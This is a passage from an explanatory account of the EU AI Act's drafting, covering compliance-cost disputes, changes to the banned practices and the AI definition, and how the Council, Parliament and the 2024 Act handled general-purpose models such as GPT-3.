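The Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000, or roughly 4% of the value of an average high-risk system, which it assumed to be about €170,000. The organisation using the system would bear the recurring costs, which were for human oversight.

In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that campaigns for policies favourable to data-driven technology, published a far higher estimate. It calculated that the law would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and cut investment in AI by almost 20%. It also estimated that a small or medium-sized firm with a high-risk system could face costs of up to €400,000.

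The Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank whose researchers had worked on the Commission's cost study, replied that September that the study did not imply a fall of almost 20% in all AI investment. The study had found a maximum overhead of about 17%, for a company that was not yet doing any of the required work. Most developers already test and document their products to some extent, and the Commission excluded from its cost estimate much of the work it assumed they would do anyway. The overhead also applied only to high-risk systems, which the Commission expected to make up 5% to 15% of AI applications. If spending were divided in the same proportion, even the full 17% would add only 0.9% to 2.6% to the cost of AI as a whole.

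The figure for a single firm is harder to dismiss. It comes mostly from the quality management system, which the cost study estimated at €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. A company needs one system for all its products, and many manufacturers of medical devices and machinery already have one. A start-up with a single recruitment product probably does not. The Commission's estimate of €6,000 to €7,000 per AI system left out this expense, so it was a poor guide to what that start-up would pay, though the €31 billion estimate of the cost to Europe was even less reliable.

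### What divided the critics, and what did not

The two camps disagreed about what to do while the risks remained uncertain. The EDPB and EDPS wanted outside checks before sale because the risks of AI were "yet to be fully understood". Glauner saw the same uncertainty as a reason to rely on existing law until a new use exposed a gap in it. The Commission used both arguments, relying on existing law to defend its narrow bans on manipulation but saying that it was not enough for recruitment or credit scoring.

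Glauner and the rights groups agreed more than their conclusions suggest. Both found Article 5 vague, though Glauner feared that it would ban too much. Glauner gave the example of a search engine with an unrepresentative database, but ignored the ban's requirements of subliminal technique, intent and harm. Both wanted a clearer boundary with data protection law. Glauner also shared the rights groups' concern about online manipulation, and regretted that the Commission had dropped specific rules on social networks from earlier drafts.

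### How the bans and the definition changed

The 2024 Act widened three of the original bans and narrowed the exceptions to the fourth:

| Practice | Proposal | 2024 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Subliminal techniques, with intent and physical or psychological harm | Also other manipulative or deceptive techniques; intent or effect is enough; any significant harm, including financial |
| Exploiting vulnerability | Age or disability, with the same intent and harm | Also a person's social or economic situation; intent or effect; any significant harm |
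| Social scoring | Public authorities | Public authorities and private companies |
| Live police identification of suspects | 32 kinds of offence, maximum sentence of at least three years | 16 kinds of offence, maximum sentence of at least four years |

The 2024 Act also banned several practices that the proposal had allowed. These include using only profiling or personality traits to predict that someone will commit a crime, building face databases by indiscriminately scraping images, and inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act did not include the general ban on recognition in public places that the data protection bodies had sought. Searching recorded footage remained lawful, but once the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027, police will usually need approval to search it for a suspect. People affected by AI gained a right to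 complain to an authority and, for many high-risk decisions, a right to an explanation.

Industry won most of the argument about the definition. The 2024 Act has no list of techniques and instead requires an AI system to operate with some autonomy and infer from its input how to produce its output. A recital excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so the college's averaging program would no longer count as AI. The 2026 amendments kept this definition but narrowed the term "safety component", so AI used in a product only for convenience or efficiency is not high-risk unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

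The same amendments added two bans, on AI that generates realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent and on AI that generates child sexual abuse material. The bans have applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider breaks these bans, even unintentionally, if its system foreseeably and reproducibly generates such material and lacks reasonable safeguards against it. An organisation using the system breaks them only if it sets out to make the material.

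## General-purpose AI and the first year in the Council and Parliament

The 2021 proposal tied most duties to a system's intended purpose. This suited software built for one use but left out AI that can serve many uses, now called general-purpose AI.

### Duties that followed the purpose

The European Commission's definition of intended purpose included "the specific context and conditions of use". A company that sells software for ranking job applicants has to name that use to find customers, which puts the product in the high-risk class. A company that sells a program for any task involving text does not need to name recruitment, credit scoring or any other listed use, and naming one would make its program high-risk too.

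Such programs already existed. The American company OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020 and began selling access to it a month later. GPT-3 is a large language model, a program trained on a huge body of text to continue whatever text it receives. It can draft a letter, translate a paragraph or answer a question. Customers send text to OpenAI's computers and get the result back, without holding a copy of the model. GPT-3 would have counted as AI under the proposal because it generates content for objectives that people set.

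Nothing in the proposal's articles ruled out the argument that a model sold for every purpose is also sold for recruitment. On that reading, its maker would have had to meet all the high-risk requirements for every listed use at once. The words "specific context" count against this reading, and it would have been unworkable because the proposal measured risk and accuracy against a particular purpose. According to the European Parliament's research service, the European Enterprises Alliance, a business group, complained that companies offering general-purpose interfaces or open-source models could not tell what obligations they would have if a customer put their products to a high-risk use.

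The Commission came closest to addressing the problem in recital 60, under which suppliers of "pre-trained models and data", among others, should cooperate with providers and users, as appropriate, to help them comply. No article repeated this request, so it was not binding. Annex IV required providers to state in their technical documentation how they had used or modified pre-trained systems from other companies, but this duty did not apply to the companies that made those systems.

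### The hiring firm with a rented model

Suppose the small firm with the applicant-ranking software rents a language model instead of training its own. It instructs the model to score each application against the job advertisement, adds a screen for recruiters, and sells the result under its own name. The firm is the provider and owes every duty in Title III, while the model's maker owes none because it never offered the model for use in hiring.

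The firm can carry out some of these duties well. For instance, it can submit the same application under a man's name and a woman's name and compare the scores, and it can write proper instructions for employers. But it has never seen the text the model learned from, so it cannot check that text for bias. If its tests show that the model scores women lower, the firm can reword its instructions to the model or add a correction, but it cannot retrain it. The maker can also change the model overnight, which may invalidate the firm's test results.

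Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius note that "appropriate equivalents" of the requirements apply to providers that reconfigure a pre-trained model. That would have eased the problem without giving the firm the missing information. A contract might have provided it. A large bank could insist on documentation before renting a model, but a firm of ten people would probably have to accept the maker's standard terms.

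An employer could also bypass the firm, paste the applications into a general text generator and ask which five people to interview. Article 28 would not have made this employer a provider, because its rule on changes of purpose covered only systems that were already high-risk, and the text generator was not. The employer might still have been a provider under the basic definition, if setting up the generator for its own recruitment counted as developing an AI system. Otherwise nobody would have owed the high-risk duties, although the applicants faced much the same risk.

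The disclosure rule for chatbots had a similar weakness, because Article 52 placed the duty on the provider. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius asked who the provider would be if someone used GPT-3 to write posts for Twitter. OpenAI supplied only the raw model. The company could have made GPT-3 end every output with "#bot", but they thought a rule requiring this would be far from technology-neutral. They also thought training the model to reveal itself would be "technically daunting", since GPT-3 can produce fake legislation as easily as a fake news article.

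California had solved this part of the problem with a 2018 law that binds the person who uses a bot to mislead people into a purchase or a vote. To enforce it, however, the authorities may have to identify the person behind an account. The Commission avoided that difficulty by regulating the product, but its rule was written for finished chatbots that a company had assembled and sold. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius suggested dropping the distinction between provider and user, because customers could increasingly configure such tools themselves.

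### Regulate the use or the model?

The European Commission said it aimed to address "risks of specific uses of AI". The case for this approach is that a language model that is harmless when writing birthday poems may do serious harm when ranking job applicants. The model's maker cannot test for uses it does not know about, and rules for the model itself would also burden harmless uses.

Companies that sold general-purpose tools mostly agreed. Microsoft and Google lobbied for the strictest duties to fall on whoever applied such a tool to a high-risk use. The legal scholars Ebers and colleagues went further and wanted to exempt open-source software altogether, according to the European Parliament's research service. AlgorithmWatch, a digital rights group, also wanted the rules to depend on a system's impact on people rather than the type of technology, but it concluded that every operator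 should have to assess that impact case by case.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, took the other side. In its August 2021 submission to the Commission, it argued that the proposal did not deal properly with AI systems that have many purposes. The case for regulating the model is that only its maker can inspect the training data and correct a fault at its source. If the maker does nothing, each customer has to discover the fault separately, and many will not.

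These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different faults. If a hiring firm uses a model to rank nurses applying for jobs in Portugal, only the firm can find out whether the rankings are fair, but only the model's maker can find out that it learned from thousands of job advertisements addressed to men. A rule that covered only uses would catch unfair rankings but often leave the problem with the training data in place.

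Regulated customers could push makers to supply documentation by choosing those who do, as defenders of the use-only approach might argue, but only if they had a choice of makers. In 2021 few companies rented out models as capable as GPT-3.

The choice also mattered outside Europe, because companies may apply EU rules worldwide and other governments may copy them. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Siegmann and Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, thought both likely for parts of the AI rules. They thought large American technology companies with high-risk systems were especially likely to apply the rules worldwide. Such companies would not want to give up the European market, and building one version of a product can be cheaper than building two, particularly if a rule affects early steps such as the choice of training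 data. By that logic, a duty on model makers would have spread further than a duty on the hiring firm, which could easily sell a separate version in Europe.

### The Council's first readings

National governments take turns chairing the Council's work for six months each. Portugal held this presidency when the proposal appeared, and Slovenia took over in July 2021. Officials in the Council's telecommunications working party did the detailed work and met eight times on the proposal between July and mid-November, according to the Council of the EU's progress report of 22 November, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021).

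Interior ministers discussed the proposal informally in July and feared that it could restrict the police too much. Telecoms ministers met by video on 15 October and supported a single law for all sectors, but they wanted technically feasible requirements, less paperwork for small firms, and more work on the law's scope and definitions.

In October Slovenia asked governments for written comments on the first 29 articles, and 18 replied. The Council put 17 of the replies into one table and circulated Italy's separately. Italy's comments show how unsettled the basics were. It wanted to limit the definition of AI to software "based on machine learning or self-running algorithms", but also worried that a definition limited to software would miss AI built directly into chips. On the definition of intended purpose, it asked only whether the objective had to be specifically addressed.

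The Council of the EU listed the main complaints in its progress report. Many governments found the requirements for high-risk systems vague, and a number objected to the demand for complete and error-free data. Several pointed out that most duties fell on the provider, although AI often passes through a chain of companies whose roles are hard to separate. They suggested reconsidering who should be responsible for what.

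### The Slovenian compromise text

At the end of November, Slovenia presented the first compromise text, a redraft meant to bring governments closer together. The text, dated 29 November, has the same title as the progress report, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). It mainly revised the first seven articles and the first three annexes, because Slovenia had run out of time for Articles 8 to 22, which include the requirements for high-risk systems.

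The main changes, apart from those on general-purpose AI, were:

| Subject | Change to the proposal |
|---|---|
| Scope | Excludes national security, and AI used only for research and development |
| Definition of AI | A system must work out how to reach its objectives by learning, reasoning or modelling |
| Social scoring | The ban also covers private companies |
| Exploiting vulnerability | The ban also covers people who are vulnerable because of their social or economic situation |
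| Live identification by police | Others may run the systems on behalf of the police, and the list of permitted aims is slightly longer |
| High-risk list | Adds insurance, digital infrastructure and the control of emissions and pollution; removes crime analytics |

The two wider bans later became law. Most changes affecting police and security services loosened the rules, while companies faced wider bans and a longer high-risk list. This is unsurprising, since the governments negotiating the text had police forces that would have had to follow it. In *Proposed EU AI Act*, a commentary on the compromise, Kazim, Güçlütürk and colleagues (2022) considered much of the original largely unchanged but some of the changes significant.

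One new provision, Article 52a, dealt with "general purpose AI systems". A recital described these as able to perform generally applicable functions, such as speech recognition, translation, question answering or video generation. The category was therefore much wider than models like GPT-3 and included ordinary speech recognition programs.

Under Article 52a, selling or using a general-purpose system would not by itself bring that system under the regulation. Anyone who sold such a system under their own name for a purpose the regulation covered, or used it for such a purpose, would become the provider. So would anyone who built it into a product with such a purpose, whether or not they modified it. The same rules would apply to open-source systems. The accompanying recital added that makers of general-purpose systems should cooperate with providers and users "as appropriate", which repeated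 the unenforceable request in recital 60.

*Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope*, published by the European think tank Open Future (2021), summarised the change in its title. The makers of general-purpose AI would have been excluded, but their customers would have had more obligations. The employer who pasted job applications into a text generator would clearly have been a provider, with all of a provider's duties. Someone who ran a Twitter account with GPT-3 would have had to disclose that it was a bot. Read literally, Article 52a included private individuals, because it covered any person and did not repeat the exemption for personal use.

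Slovenia had therefore made the party that knew least about the model responsible. The progress report explained that the maker of a general-purpose system may have little or no influence over whether a finished product complies. The maker has little influence over how an employer uses a ranking, but the hiring firm has just as little over how the maker trained the model.

The solution lasted less than six months. France, which held the presidency from January 2022, proposed in May to delete Article 52a and impose some of the high-risk duties on general-purpose systems that "may be used as high risk AI systems", according to Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022). Under this wording, a maker would have some duties even if only its customers put the system to high-risk uses.

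### Parliament's slower start

Parliament took a position on police use of AI before deciding who would handle the proposal. On 6 October 2021 it adopted a resolution on AI in criminal law by 377 votes to 248, with 62 abstentions. The resolution called for a permanent ban on automated recognition of people in public spaces, and for bans on private facial recognition databases and on predictive policing based on behavioural data. It was not binding, but it showed that a majority wanted much stricter limits than the Commission had proposed, while the Council was moving towards looser ones.

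The proposal concerned both the single market and fundamental rights, so more than one parliamentary committee had a claim to it. Parliament provisionally gave it to the committee on the internal market and consumer protection. In June 2021 that committee appointed Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, as rapporteur, the member who drafts Parliament's amendments and leads its negotiations. The committee on civil liberties also wanted the proposal, and in late November the Council of the EU still described the decision on which committee would lead as pending.

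Parliament settled the matter in December by giving the two committees joint responsibility. Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal who chaired Parliament's special committee on AI, became co-rapporteur for the civil liberties committee. The two committees held their first joint debate on 25 January 2022, nine months after the proposal. By then the Council's officials had gone through the whole text and drafted the first rule on general-purpose AI.

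Benifei and Tudorache published their draft report in April 2022. They proposed banning predictions of whether particular people will commit crimes. They also proposed expanding the high-risk list to include AI that writes articles and other complex texts that pass for human work. This addition came closer to covering GPT-3 than anything on the Commission's list.

### What became of the gap

The 2024 Act regulates both the use and the model. It has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XII* reproduces the definition, which covers models capable of "competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". Their makers must give technical documentation to companies that build on them, so the hiring firm can now get information that recital 60 only encouraged suppliers to share. Most open-source models are exempt from this duty, but the makers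 of the most powerful models, open or not, must also assess and reduce large-scale risks. These rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and makers of older ones have until August 2027 to comply. A voluntary code of practice published on 10 July 2025 describes how makers can meet their duties on transparency, copyright and safety. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test models itself and fine their makers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.
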